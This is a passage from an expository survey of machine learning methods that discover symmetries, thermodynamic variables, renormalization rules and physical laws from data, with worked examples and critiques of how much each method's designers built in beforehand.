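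The researchers have to choose the number of generators, so they try successive values. When the label was distance from the origin, training in the plane succeeded with one generator and failed with more. With two, the program often returned the same rotation twice, once with the opposite sign. In other runs it returned two orthogonal matrices that were not both symmetries. The researchers could recognize both kinds of failure because the loss stayed high. In three dimensions, training succeeded with one or three generators but not with two or four. In four dimensions, it succeeded with up to four and with six, but not with five or seven. The largest successful number is the dimension of the full algebra, which is n(n − 1)/2 for rotations in n dimensions. In ten dimensions, the program found all 45 generators.

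It also found the six generators of the Lorentz group, but the label was t² − x² − y² − z². That formula is the metric, which LieGAN had to recover but these researchers supplied. Once the metric is given, the group follows by algebra, so the result is almost no evidence about what other learners would find in nature. The labels were also exact, and the researchers left noisy data for later work. They had not expected a closed set of four generators in four dimensions, so they cannot have built it in deliberately. However, the existence of that set is a fact about rotation groups that they could confirm on paper, rather than a discovery about a physical system.

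### Coordinates that reveal a hidden symmetry

A symmetry can be hard to see in the wrong coordinates, just as a circle drawn on a rubber sheet no longer looks round when the sheet is stretched. Liu and Tegmark's program looks for coordinates that make such symmetries visible. It starts from known equations of motion or a known spacetime metric, and the user picks a candidate symmetry from a list. Each candidate corresponds to a differential equation that holds only in coordinates where the symmetry is visible. An invertible neural network changes the coordinates and is trained to reduce the violation of this equation. If the violation falls below 0.001, a second program searches for an exact formula for the new coordinates.

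The method worked on all six test systems. Liu and Tegmark had hidden the symmetry in three of them by distorting the coordinates. For small swings of a double pendulum, the program found the normal modes, which oscillate independently. It also found that one metric for an expanding universe describes ordinary empty space in unusual coordinates.

The best-known example is the Schwarzschild metric of a non-rotating black hole, which appears to break down at the horizon, at radius r = 2M (in units where the speed of light and the gravitational constant are 1). The program replaced the time t by

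t′ = t + 2M[2u + ln((u − 1)/(u + 1))], where u = √(r/2M).

In Painlevé–Gullstrand coordinates, the metric has no singularity at the black hole's horizon. At any fixed value of the time coordinate t′, space is flat, so its geometry is the same after a shift in any direction. According to Liu and Tegmark, physicists took 17 years after Schwarzschild's work to find this hidden symmetry.

The program had an easier task than those physicists. Liu and Tegmark supplied the metric and told the program to look for symmetry under shifts in space. They also used the black hole's rotational symmetry to reduce the search from four coordinates to two, r and t. Much of the physicists' difficulty was presumably in knowing what to look for, and the program can look only for symmetries on its list. The new coordinates are also not always unique. For a body in uniform motion, infinitely many choices make the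 symmetry equally visible.

### Nonlinear symmetries, and methods from 2025 and 2026

*Latent Space Symmetry Discovery* (2023) introduced LaLiGAN, which combines a search for coordinates with LieGAN's search for generators. Its linear transformations act on the latent variables of an autoencoder, so the symmetry can be nonlinear in the original measurements. The paper's guarantee covers compact groups, such as rotations, but not groups with unbounded parameters, such as boosts, although some experiments also recovered non-compact groups.

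If the encoder can be any function, though, symmetries are too easy to find. For every system, a change of variables can locally straighten the trajectories into parallel lines. This gives the system local conservation laws, and it also gives it local symmetries, because shifting the lines in any direction leaves the same set of lines. A nonlinear symmetry is therefore informative only if it extends over a large region or needs only a simple encoder.

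Several groups now look for generators written as formulas. *Symmetry Discovery Beyond Affine Transformations* (2024) builds them from a fixed list of functions, mainly polynomials. *LieDiscover*, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), lets the list grow. Their program takes data from a system that varies in space and time and estimates the differential equation that governs it. It then solves a linear condition like the one for the circle, starting with a short list of functions. A network proposes additional expressions, and training rewards those that reveal more generators without being too complicated. On eight test equations, the program recovered generators containing high powers, exponentials and trigonometric functions. If the estimated equation is correct, these generators are symmetries of the law and not only of the sample, because the condition is derived from that equation.

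The number of generators a program finds still depends on its list of functions. The heat equation, for example, sets the rate at which a temperature u changes over time equal to its second derivative in space. Adding any solution, such as e⁻ᵗ sin x, to another gives a solution, so the equation has infinitely many generators. A program reports only those that its functions can express, which is why Li, Ma and colleagues define their count relative to the chosen list. They also warn that a finite sample can produce spurious generators, as the two-point version of the circle example did.

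*Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (2026) also distinguishes a system's symmetries from what a sample reveals of them, defining the true algebra separately from the algebra estimated from finite observations. *Data-driven discovery of intrinsic Lie point symmetries of differential equation systems* (2026) starts from the limitation that the classical method for finding symmetries needs an explicit equation and cannot work directly on data. General-purpose language models can now carry out such derivations when given the equation. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the physicist Alex Lupsasca reports that GPT-5 Pro derived symmetries of waves around a rotating black hole from the wave equation. Because the model had the equation, the result does not show whether observations alone determine a symmetry.

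### What the designers fixed

| Method | Input | Result | Fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augerino | Labelled images | Range of each transformation | Six generators |
| SymmetryGAN | Samples | One transformation at a time | Linear action with shifts, reference distribution |
| LieGAN | Samples, with labels in some tasks | Generators | Linear action, maximum number of generators, which measurements can mix |
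| LieGG | Trained network and its data | Generators | Linear action |
| Forestano and colleagues | Points and exact labels | Generators and structure constants | Label function (for the Lorentz group, the metric), number of generators in each run |
| Liu and Tegmark | Known equations or metric | Coordinates | List of candidate symmetries |
| LieDiscover | Solutions of an unknown equation | Generators as formulas | Possible terms of the equation, operations allowed in formulas |

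*LieAugmenter* (2025) describes LieFlow, a program from the same year. LieFlow also belongs with the methods that start from a list, because its designers specify a large group and the program finds the subgroup that fits the data.

### The algebra and the choice of generators

Two runs that find the same group usually return different generators. In three dimensions, one run by Forestano and colleagues gave a rotation about the y axis and two rotations about axes halfway between the x and z directions. Any three independent rotations would have worked equally well. The set of generators is called a basis, and the choice of basis is a convention.

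The dimension of the algebra, three in this case, does not depend on the basis, but the structure constants do. If we double every generator, [2Lx, 2Ly] = 4Lz, which is twice the new generator 2Lz, so the constants double. The *isomorphism class* also stays the same under a change of basis. Two algebras belong to the same class if some change of basis makes their commutators identical.

Dimension alone does not determine an algebra's class. The boosts along x and y and the rotation about z also form a three-dimensional algebra, but [Kx, Ky] = −Lz, and no real change of basis turns this algebra into that of the three rotations. The sign reflects a physical difference, which is that continuing a rotation eventually brings everything back to where it started, while continuing a boost never does. Forestano and colleagues describe algebras made of one rotation and two boosts as equivalent to the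 rotations of space, which must be a slip.

A reparametrisation of the measurements also preserves the dimension and the class, which makes them good candidates for observer-independence. But a learner can find them only if its search allows for the coordinates it has. Suppose another observer's instruments report u = x³ and v = y³ for the points on the circle. The rotation is still a symmetry of her data, but it no longer acts linearly. If she looks for a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) acting on (u, v), the condition becomes

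ax³y + by⁴ + cx⁴ + dxy³ = 0

at every point of the circle, and its only solution is a = b = c = d = 0. A program restricted to linear transformations would tell her that the circle has no continuous symmetry at all.

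## Learning thermodynamic variables from microscopic data

A pendulum or a planet has few state variables, and a good description keeps them all. Thermodynamics instead discards nearly all of the thousands of state variables in a gas of a thousand particles, which makes it the part of physics closest to the natural abstraction hypothesis.

The *microstate* of a gas is the position and velocity of every particle. Its *macrostate* is the values of a few macrovariables, such as energy, volume and number of particles. *Coarse-graining* means replacing a detailed description with a shorter one. *Entropy* measures how much detail a macrostate leaves out. It is the logarithm of the number of microstates that share the macrostate, multiplied by a constant that sets the units. If a dilute gas of N particles doubles in volume with the same energy, each particle has twice as many places to be, so the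 entropy rises by N ln 2 in units where the constant is 1. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a thermally insulated system does not fall, apart from small random fluctuations.

### A network that learned which state came later

Kuroyanagi and Yuge (2025), in *Deep learning of thermodynamic laws from microscopic dynamics*, simulated a two-dimensional gas of 500 to 2,000 particles in an insulated box. One wall was a piston, which moved in steps until the box was half its original length, moved back out, and repeated this cycle three times. After each step, the researchers let the gas settle and then took five snapshots in quick succession. They ran 448 simulations, varying the number of particles, piston speed and step size.

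The network received two sets of snapshots from the same simulation and had to pick the later one. The same subnetwork reduced each set to a single number, S, and the network calculated the probability that the second set was later as 1/(1 + e^−(S₂ − S₁)). It picked correctly 95.3 per cent of the time on new simulations.

Energy alone does not solve this task, because the piston raises the energy on the way in and lowers it on the way out. In a dilute two-dimensional gas, a very slow compression to half the volume doubles the energy, and a very slow expansion halves it again, so energy times volume stays constant. A fast piston meets extra resistance from the particles that pile up in front of it, and gets less of a push from the thinned-out gas behind it when it retreats. It therefore puts in more energy than it takes back, and energy times volume rises in both directions. The textbook entropy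 of this gas is, up to a constant,

N ln[u(v − b)]

where u is the energy per particle, v is the volume per particle, and b is a small correction for the space that particles take up. When Kuroyanagi and Yuge plotted S against this formula, the points lay close to a straight line for each number of particles. The lines for different numbers of particles had different slopes and offsets, which is unsurprising, since the network never had to compare gases of different sizes.

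They also tested S against axioms that the physicists Elliott Lieb and Jakob Yngvason use to derive entropy. The axioms concern a relation between states, in which X precedes Y if an adiabatic process (roughly, one without heat exchange) can turn X into Y. If this relation satisfies all six axioms and any two states of a system are comparable, it determines the entropy almost uniquely.

| Axiom | Test | Result |
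|---|---|---|
| A state is equivalent to itself | Rerun the simulation from a different microstate with the same macrostate | S nearly the same (R² = 0.995) |
| If X precedes Y and Y precedes Z, X precedes Z | None needed | True of any single number |
| Two systems placed side by side keep their order | Join pairs of images | Order kept in 99.95% of cases |
| Parts of systems keep the order of the wholes | Mask 10 to 50% of each image | Order kept in 94.2% of cases |
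| Dividing a system changes nothing | Insert a wall into the box | S nearly the same (R² = 0.995) |
| A tiny addition does not change the order | Embed a small piece of another state | Agreement approached 100% as the piece shrank |

Entropy should also be additive, and S nearly was. For images made from parts of two states, S matched the weighted sum of its values for the separate states with an R² of 0.977.

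### How much of the entropy was in the task

The labels recorded which state followed which in an insulated box. Lieb and Yngvason define entropy by which state *can* follow which under the same conditions, so the labels were almost the definition of entropy. For a fixed number of particles, only the entropy and increasing functions of it never fall under these conditions, so a network that orders all such pairs correctly must use one of them. If it used u²v, for example, it would get slow expansions wrong, because u²v falls during them, and if it used uv², it would get slow compressions wrong. The network's design also reduced each state to one number, which guarantees that any two states are comparable. Lieb and Yngvason need further axioms to derive that property.

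The ordering is therefore weak evidence that other learners would arrive at entropy, but the task did not guarantee all of the experiment's results. S was nearly a linear function of the entropy, although a curved increasing function would have put every pair in the same order. The network also gave sensible values for joined, masked and partitioned gases, although it had trained only on ordinary ones. The architecture may be partly responsible for these results, because a convolutional network applies the same filters to every part of an image, which may make additive quantities especially easy to learn.

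The best evidence about the gas itself comes from the first axiom. Two runs with the same macrostate have completely different particle positions, yet S was almost the same for both. This supports abstractability, since one number computed from a brief observation of the particles was enough to order the states.

*THINNs* (2025) describes other recent networks that learn energy and entropy functions within a thermodynamic framework their designers specify. Even so, the data need not determine the entropy completely. *Variational Neural Networks for Observable Thermodynamics (V-NOTS)* (2025) treats entropy as not directly measurable, and an arbitrary constant in it remains after training.

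### Learning how irreversible a process is

Networks can also learn from whole recordings. Seif, Hafezi and Jarzynski (2019), in *Machine learning the thermodynamic arrow of time*, trained networks to judge whether a film was running forwards. In their simplest case, a moving trap drags a microscopic particle through a fluid. The forward films show the trap moving from A to B. The backward films are recordings of the trap moving from B to A, played in reverse, so the trap appears to move from A to B in every film. The particle usually lags behind the trap in forward films and runs ahead of it in backward ones, but random collisions blur the difference.

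Physicists already know the best possible answer. If W is the work done on the system and ΔF is the change in its free energy (the least work that the change requires on average), then

probability that the film runs forwards = 1 / (1 + e^−(W − ΔF)/kT)

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. When the dissipated work, W − ΔF, is 2kT, the probability is 88 per cent, and when it is zero, the film gives no clue. The networks' probabilities closely followed this formula. Nobody had told them about dissipated work, but the best answer depends on nothing else, so any learner that does this task perfectly must compute it or something equivalent. In the simplest cases, as Seif and colleagues point out, the work is just a weighted sum of the inputs, which is exactly what their simplest classifier computes.

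Kim, Bae and colleagues (2020), in *Learning entropy production via neural networks*, built a network that gives the amount of entropy produced by each step of a process. It takes two successive states, s and s′, and outputs

ΔS(s, s′) = h(s, s′) − h(s′, s)

where h is what the network learns. Swapping the states changes the sign of ΔS, so a reversed step removes as much entropy as the original step produced. Training maximises the average of ΔS − e^−ΔS over the recording. Suppose the system goes from A to B three times as often as from B to A. The average is then highest when ΔS for the step from A to B is ln 3, or about 1.10. Kim and colleagues prove that in a steady state the best value is always the logarithm of this ratio of frequencies, which is the definition of entropy production.

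In simulations of beads joined by springs and kept at different temperatures, the network's estimates of entropy production matched the exact values with an R² of 0.993 for two beads and 0.966 for five. For 64 and 128 beads, its estimate of the average rate was off by more than 10 per cent. *Attaining entropy production and dissipation maps from Brownian movies via neural networks* (2021) uses the same objective on successive frames of video. These networks are useful for measuring entropy production, but the solution to their objective is entropy production by definition, so we can infer little from their success about whether a learner with a different objective would learn that quantity.

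Kim and colleagues also tested the network on partial data. A particle moved between three positions while a force switched on and off, and the network received only the positions. In general, a network can learn only a lower bound on the true entropy production from such data. Two observers with different sensors could therefore assign different entropy productions to the same particle, each correct for the data that observer had.

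*Machine learning the arrow of time in solid-state spins* (Meng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory version of the arrow-of-time task. The experiment used ten spins in a diamond, with the nuclear spins initially hotter than the single electron spin, and produced 90,000 recordings, half forward and half backward. A network trained with labels identified the direction about 92 per cent of the time, and a clustering program without labels separated the two kinds with 90.6 per cent accuracy. The intermediate measurements make the process irreversible, and in simulations without them the network's accuracy fell to chance.

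The clustering result is limited evidence of an unprompted discovery of the arrow of time, because the experiment made the clustering fairly easy. Heat flowed between the spins in the forward process, but the reverse process started close to maximum entropy, so its energies hardly changed. A program could separate the recordings by this difference in energies without representing entropy.

### Three coordinates for a polymer

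Chen, Soh and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one that studied pendulum videos, looked for macrovariables in a system that has no standard ones. In *Constructing Custom Thermodynamics Using Deep Learning*, they simulated polymer chains in a flow that stretches them. Each chain had 300 beads joined by rigid rods, and it took 900 coordinates to describe its shape. Chains of similar initial length took very different times to unfold, so length alone does not predict a chain's behavior.

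The researchers chose one coordinate in advance, the chain's extension along the flow. The network had to find two more that, together with the extension, determine how the extension changes. It also had to describe the motion of the three coordinates, Z, in the form

dZ/dt = −[M(Z) + W(Z)] ∇V(Z) + noise.

The function V resembles an energy landscape. M makes the chain move downhill and lose energy, while W moves it along the contours without loss. The form of the equation generalises the physicist Lars Onsager's principle for systems near equilibrium. Training determined M, W, V and the strength of the noise, but not this form. Chen, Soh and colleagues prove that if the microscopic motion has this form, a sufficiently smooth and accurate reduced description will approximately have it too, as long as the noise is small. The form is therefore reasonable for a polymer, though they warn that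 it may not suit chaotic systems.

The researchers chose three coordinates by trial and error, without measuring an intrinsic dimension. Two could not handle a symmetry of the problem, and more than three hardly improved the predictions. To interpret the two learned coordinates, they calculated which small changes in a chain's shape affected each one most. One coordinate tracked the distance between the chain's ends along the flow, and the other tracked how folded the chain was. Stretched chains lay at the low points of the landscape. Folded chains lay at saddle points, where a chain can stay for a long time before sliding off, which explains why some unfold so slowly. The researchers used this to make folded chains unfold much faster, by switching the flow off until random motion had carried a chain in a favourable direction and then switching it on again.

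These coordinates are useful, but the network's design made them easier to find. Its encoder adds a neural network's output to the first two principal components, the directions in which the recorded shapes vary most. A chain stretched along one axis should vary mainly by its ends moving apart, and next by both ends moving to the same side of its middle. These motions nearly match the researchers' definitions of end-to-end distance and foldedness. Training also rewarded coordinates from which a decoder could rebuild the whole shape. The coordinates may therefore reflect a general statistical preference for large variations as much as they reflect what determines unfolding.

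To test this experimentally, the researchers stretched single DNA molecules with an electric field. For two molecules that looked alike at first, positions on the learned landscape correctly indicated which would stretch faster, long before a person could have told. The images did not show the position of every part of the molecule, so the researchers estimated the learned coordinates from the molecule's ends, using scaling factors that matched the experiment to the simulation. The test supports end-to-end distance and foldedness as good variables for DNA, but it used only two molecules and mostly bypassed the encoder. The researchers also confirmed a prediction that extension and end-to-end distance fluctuate together in stretched molecules, but this is hard to avoid when the ends of the molecule are also its furthest points.

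The program also worked on a simulated epidemic. Given the average numbers of infected and susceptible people, it learned one extra coordinate, which corresponded to how much the two groups overlapped in space.

### What a region reveals about distant regions

For Wentworth, an abstraction is a summary of the information that matters far away. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, had already turned almost the same idea into a training objective. Their program receives snapshots of a lattice and divides each into a small block, a buffer around it, and the environment beyond the buffer. It then looks for a rule that turns the block into a short summary H with as much information as possible about the environment E. The quantity to maximise is the mutual information

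I(H : E) = Σ P(h, e) log₂[P(h, e) / (P(h) P(e))]

where the sum covers all values h of the summary and e of the environment. The program ignores the buffer, because otherwise the summary would mostly describe the block's immediate neighbours.

They tried it on the Ising model, a grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. When the network had to summarise each block of four spins as one of two values, it gave all four spins equal weight, which amounts to a majority vote. Physicists use the same rule for this model in the renormalisation group, a method that repeatedly coarse-grains a system to find what matters at large scales. By applying its rule up to four times, the program located to within 1 per cent the temperature at which the grid changes from ordered to disordered.

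The other test system consisted of dimers, short rods that cover a lattice so that each site belongs to exactly one rod. Its large-scale behaviour depends on quantities that resemble electric fields rather than rods. The program found these quantities and ignored a conspicuous pattern of paired spins that the researchers had added as noise, because the pairs had no effect at a distance. Similar networks trained to reproduce the data found different patterns, so the result depended on the training objective. The program recovered the information in the fields, but not in the usual coordinates. When the summary had two variables, one matched the vertical field and the other matched the sum of the vertical and horizontal fields.

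A chain of spins is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose neighbours agree three times out of four, the block is two adjacent spins, and the buffer is one spin on each side. Each possible summary of the block then gives the following amount of information about the rest of the chain.

| Summary of the block | Bits about the environment |
|---|---|
| Both spins | 0.090 |
| Sum of the spins (three possible values) | 0.068 |
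| One of the spins | 0.056 |
| Majority vote, with a coin toss for ties | 0.050 |

If the summary can have only two values, copying one spin works better than taking a vote, because the coin tosses that break ties add noise. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues, 2018) found the same preference in chains and showed that copying also gives the simplest law for the coarser chain, in which only neighbours interact. In two dimensions the vote does better. If three values are allowed, the sum beats a single spin even in the chain. The best macrovariable therefore depends partly on the kind of summary people permit, and Lenggenhager and colleagues note that researchers usually fix this in advance, along with the size of the blocks.

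They also prove a result that resembles Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. If a block's summary keeps everything the block reveals about its environment, then the summaries far to its left and far to its right are independent once its value is fixed. This is one of the two conditions for a variable that translates between agents. The method does not impose the other, that the variable can be worked out from any single region. The chain in the example fails it badly, since even both spins together reveal less than a tenth of a bit about the environment. A large, cold two-dimensional grid comes much closer, because most of its spins point the same way and any sizeable patch shows which way that is. So even the method closest to the hypothesis will return a best summary for systems that have no natural abstraction in the strict sense.

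In *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation*, Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues (2021) made the search several orders of magnitude faster and ran it many times on the same system. Separate runs can return different rules, and the way the rules vary reveals the system's symmetries. For quantum systems, *Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models* (2026) requires each step to preserve all of a region's mutual information with the rest of the system. A step meets this requirement exactly when it can be undone by acting on that region alone.

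### Scale, equilibrium and the choice of future

In all of these experiments, people decided what would count as macroscopic.

| Method | Scale | Relation to equilibrium | What the output had to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuroyanagi and Yuge | Whole gas, one number | Snapshots only after the gas had settled | Which state came later |
| Kim and colleagues | Whichever variables the recording contained | Steady state, driven from outside | Direction of each step |
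| Chen, Soh and colleagues | Whole chain, three numbers | Away from equilibrium, but in Onsager's generalised form | Future extension |
| Koch-Janusz and Ringel | Size of block and buffer | Equilibrium samples | Spins beyond the buffer |

Some of these choices matter less than they seem to. *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (2023) compresses a system's present state while keeping information about its future, and finds that the most predictive variables correspond to the patterns that decay most slowly. As the Telephone Theorem would suggest, an observer who wants to predict the distant future has few variables to choose from, while one who wants to predict only the next moment has many more. We should therefore expect learners that need predictions across long times or distances to agree on thermodynamic variables, whatever their other goals.

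The methods also suit different systems. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), Koch-Janusz and Ringel's method works best on systems that look similar everywhere. It is therefore a better test of the hypothesis for magnets than for gearboxes.

Far from equilibrium, the familiar thermodynamic variables can summarise a system poorly. Zhong, Gold and colleagues (2021), in *Learning about learning about many-body physics*, simulated 256 randomly coupled spins, repeatedly exposed them to one of five sets of magnetic fields, and then tried to identify which set the spins had experienced. Using the power the spins absorbed, a standard thermodynamic measure, they were right about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Using the latent variables of a neural network with a narrow bottleneck, trained on the spins' configurations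 without labels, they were right almost every time. The comparison favours the network because it had access to every spin, whereas the power is a single number at one moment. Still, a learner trying to reconstruct the spins' history would have good reason to use variables outside standard thermodynamics.

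## Turning data into formulas with symbolic regression

A latent variable that predicts well is still only a column of numbers, and a person has to work out what it means. *Symbolic regression* returns a formula instead. Ordinary regression adjusts the parameters of an equation whose form is fixed in advance, such as a straight line, while symbolic regression also searches for the form.

### How the search works

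Most programs store a formula as an *expression tree*, with variables and constants at the tips and operators at the other nodes. The tree for 1 − cos θ has four nodes: the minus sign, the 1, the cosine and θ. The user chooses which operators the program can use, how to measure error, and how to measure complexity, usually by counting nodes.

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, an open-source program that imitates evolution. It starts with several populations of short random formulas. It draws 12 formulas at random from a population and usually picks the one with the best score, which combines the formula's error with a penalty if formulas of that length are already common. It then copies the winner with a random change, such as a new operator or a deleted branch, and replaces the oldest formula in the population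 with the copy. Occasionally it swaps branches between two formulas instead. After many rounds, PySR simplifies the formulas, fits their constants and moves some between populations.

Throughout the search, PySR keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity. These formulas form a trade-off curve between error and length. People commonly choose the formula on the curve where error falls most per added node.

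The functions in the library can affect which formula is selected. Suppose the data are the potential energy of a pendulum at angles up to 1 radian (57 degrees) from hanging straight down, in units that make the true formula 1 − cos θ. The table compares the formulas available with and without a cosine in the library, each with its best-fitting constants.

| Library | Formula | Nodes | Largest error up to 1 radian | Prediction for an upside-down pendulum (true value 2) |
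|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, −, ×, cos | 1 − cos θ | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| +, −, × | 0.471θ² | 5 | 0.011 | 4.65 |
| +, −, × | 0.4995θ² − 0.0399θ⁴ | 11 | 0.0001 | 1.04 |

If the program can use the cosine, the shortest of these formulas is also exact; otherwise, the choice depends on the quality of the data. If the measurements are accurate only to about 0.02, the six extra nodes of the longest formula don't improve the fit, so the program would choose 0.471θ². But that is the formula for a spring, whose energy is proportional to the square of its displacement. The program would therefore model the pendulum as a spring, missing that larger swings take longer and that a pendulum can go over the top.

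Cranmer openly treats the library of operators as a prior. Epidemiologists often use exponentials and seldom need Bessel functions, so he lets users supply any operators they like, and PySR handles a Bessel function the same way as a plus sign. He thinks the simplest expression is the one its reader finds easiest to interpret, so users can also redefine complexity, and the formula PySR selects depends on the reader by design.

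### BACON and the choice of inputs

Pat Langley's BACON, a program from the late 1970s, searched for formulas using rules of thumb. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio, and if one fell as the other rose, it tried their product. One example uses a planet's distance D from the Sun, in units of Earth's distance, and its orbital period P in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
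|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the Sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these two terms as well. The result, D³/P², is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law.

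David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in 1992, in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*, that BACON's designers had given it only the relevant variables. Kepler had to decide for himself which features of the planets' motion to compare, and they argued that this was the difficult part of the discovery.

### Hamiltonians without prior knowledge of physics

In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson tracked the motion of real devices, including springs and a double pendulum, and used an evolutionary search to look for laws. A program that looks only for constants will find useless ones, such as sin²θ + cos²θ, which equals 1 however the pendulum moves. To rule these out, Schmidt and Lipson required the slopes of a formula to match the way the measured variables change relative to each other, as Kazakçı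 (2014) explains in *Conceptive Artificial Intelligence*. He adds that the kind of law the program found depended on the kind of variables it was given, and that only someone who already knew the physics could recognise the results as theoretical concepts.

Schmidt and Lipson wrote that their algorithm had found Hamiltonians and Lagrangians without "any prior knowledge about physics". Hillar and Sommer dispute this in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"* (2012). *Science*, which had published the original paper, rejected their comment, but its main argument is short enough to check by hand.

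Take two measured variables, x and y, and a candidate formula f. Let s be the observed rate at which x changes with y along the trajectory, dx/dy. The published method for systems with more than two variables defines

δf/δy = ∂f/∂y + s ∂f/∂x

δf/δx = ∂f/∂x + (1/s) ∂f/∂y

and predicts that s equals δf/δy divided by δf/δx. But s times the second expression is the first expression, so the prediction is s for every f. For example, if s = 2 and the slopes of f are ∂f/∂x = 3 and ∂f/∂y = 5, the prediction is 11 ÷ 5.5 = 2. Other slopes would give 2 as well. The fitness, a formula's score in the search, is minus the average of

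log(1 + |s − predicted s|),

so every formula scores zero, which is also the best possible score.

Schmidt and Lipson did this calculation for the energy of a double pendulum and took the agreement as confirmation that the method had identified the right law, although any other formula would have agreed just as well. When Hillar and Sommer calculated the published fitness on Schmidt and Lipson's own spring data, it was flat across candidate formulas.

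A search with a flat fitness could not have found sensible laws, so the program presumably used something else. Hillar and Sommer think it used ordinary partial derivatives and rewarded formulas for which

(∂f/∂y) / (∂f/∂x) ± (dx/dt) / (dy/dt)

is close to zero. Let x be a position and y its velocity, v. With the plus sign, the condition becomes

(dx/dt) ∂f/∂x + (dv/dt) ∂f/∂v = 0.

The Hamiltonian satisfies this because of Hamilton's equations, and so does any function of the Hamiltonian. Hillar and Sommer suggest that the program returned the Hamiltonian itself because it allowed only small expression trees.

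With the minus sign, the two terms must be equal instead. For a Lagrangian ½mv² − V(x), where V is the potential energy, this gives m dv/dt = −dV/dx, which is Newton's second law. This works only if the kinetic energy is a sum of terms like ½mv². In a double pendulum, the kinetic energy also depends on the angle between the arms, which may be why Schmidt and Lipson found that system's Hamiltonian but not its Lagrangian. They mention in their supplement that ignoring the sign can lead to differences between Lagrangian and Hamiltonian equations. If Hillar and Sommer are right, a sign in the scoring rule determined whether the program found a Hamiltonian or a Lagrangian.

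This builds in more physics for some systems than for others. For a single spring, the version with the plus sign requires only that f stay constant, which is a weak assumption. With more variables, testing one position and its velocity at a time is more restrictive. For a planet moving in a plane, energy passes the test for x and its velocity, and separately for y and its velocity. Angular momentum generally fails both tests, because it stays constant only when the changes from the two pairs cancel. Such a test therefore favours energy over angular momentum, although both are conserved.

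Hillar and Sommer also propose a fitness function that explicitly includes Hamilton's equations. On the spring data, it had the same optimum as their reinterpretation of the original function. This supports their interpretation but does not prove what the original program computed.

### Fixed lists of terms, and tests for structure

SINDy (Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics), which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced in 2016, builds equations from a user's list of candidate terms, such as 1, x, v, x², xv and v², instead of searching over trees. It writes the rate of change of each state variable as a weighted sum of these terms, then uses a sparse fit to set as many weights as possible to zero. For the spring with stiffness 4 and mass 1, it should find dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −4x, with the other ten weights equal to zero.

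The fit is fast, but it can recover only formulas that its list can express, as Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) point out in *ERBench*. Bukowski and colleagues used the same kind of sparse fit in their study of conserved quantities and recovered the pendulum's exact energy, 0.50ω² − 9.81 cos θ. They had given the program the true energy as its target and included cos θ in the list, and they describe the result as a check on their software rather than a discovery.

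AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark introduced in 2020, tries to break a problem into easier ones before searching. It uses units, since a formula for a force must come out in newtons, which rules out most combinations of variables. It also tests for symmetry. If moving two bodies by the same amount never changes the output, the program can replace their two positions with the difference between them. Another test is for separability. If f(a, b) is a function of a times a function of b, then

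f(a, b) × f(a′, b′) = f(a, b′) × f(a′, b)

for all values, and the program can look for the two functions separately.

People supply the units, but the data determine whether a symmetry or a separation holds. A successful test is therefore some evidence about the system, although the designers chose which structures to test for. Udrescu and Tegmark tried the program on formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Cranmer objects that these problems include the physical constants, which the scientists who found the laws also had to discover.

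### Force laws from a graph network

Searching over trees becomes impractical when many bodies interact. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) first train a neural network and then fit formulas to its parts. They use a graph network, which treats bodies as points and each pair of bodies as a link. One subnetwork takes in the properties of a pair and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The program adds up the messages each body receives, and another subnetwork turns the sum into the body's acceleration. If each subnetwork could correspond to any of a billion formulas, searching for both at once would mean trying 10¹⁸ combinations, while fitting each trained subnetwork separately would mean trying only two billion formulas.

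They trained such networks on simulated particles and checked whether the messages were forces. The table gives the R² between the messages and weighted sums of the true force components, in two and three dimensions.

| Force | 100 numbers per message | As many numbers as dimensions | 100 numbers, with a penalty on their size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 0.03, 0.04 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Attraction falling as 1/r | 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
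| Attraction falling as 1/r² | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.98 |
| Electric charges | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.95, 0.98 | 0.00, 0.00 |

The unconstrained networks also learned to predict accelerations, but their messages did not look like forces. The comparison used only the two or three numbers in each message that varied most, so the force may have been spread over the others. Either way, a learner can make these predictions without a separate variable for each component of the force.

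The near-perfect matches depend heavily on the addition step. The sum of the messages must determine the sum of the forces on a body. If a message has no more components than a force, this is possible for every arrangement of bodies only if each message is roughly a linear function of the force. Cranmer and colleagues give a mathematical version of this argument and expect the messages to be rotated forces. Forces in these simulations do add, but the network did not have to learn this from the data because its designers built the addition in.

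The researchers extracted the known force laws from the messages. They also applied the method to simulated dark matter, where nobody knew the right formula, and found a new one that uses the masses of nearby structures to predict how concentrated the matter is. The extracted formulas worked better than the network on data unlike the training data.

### Gravity from the solar system

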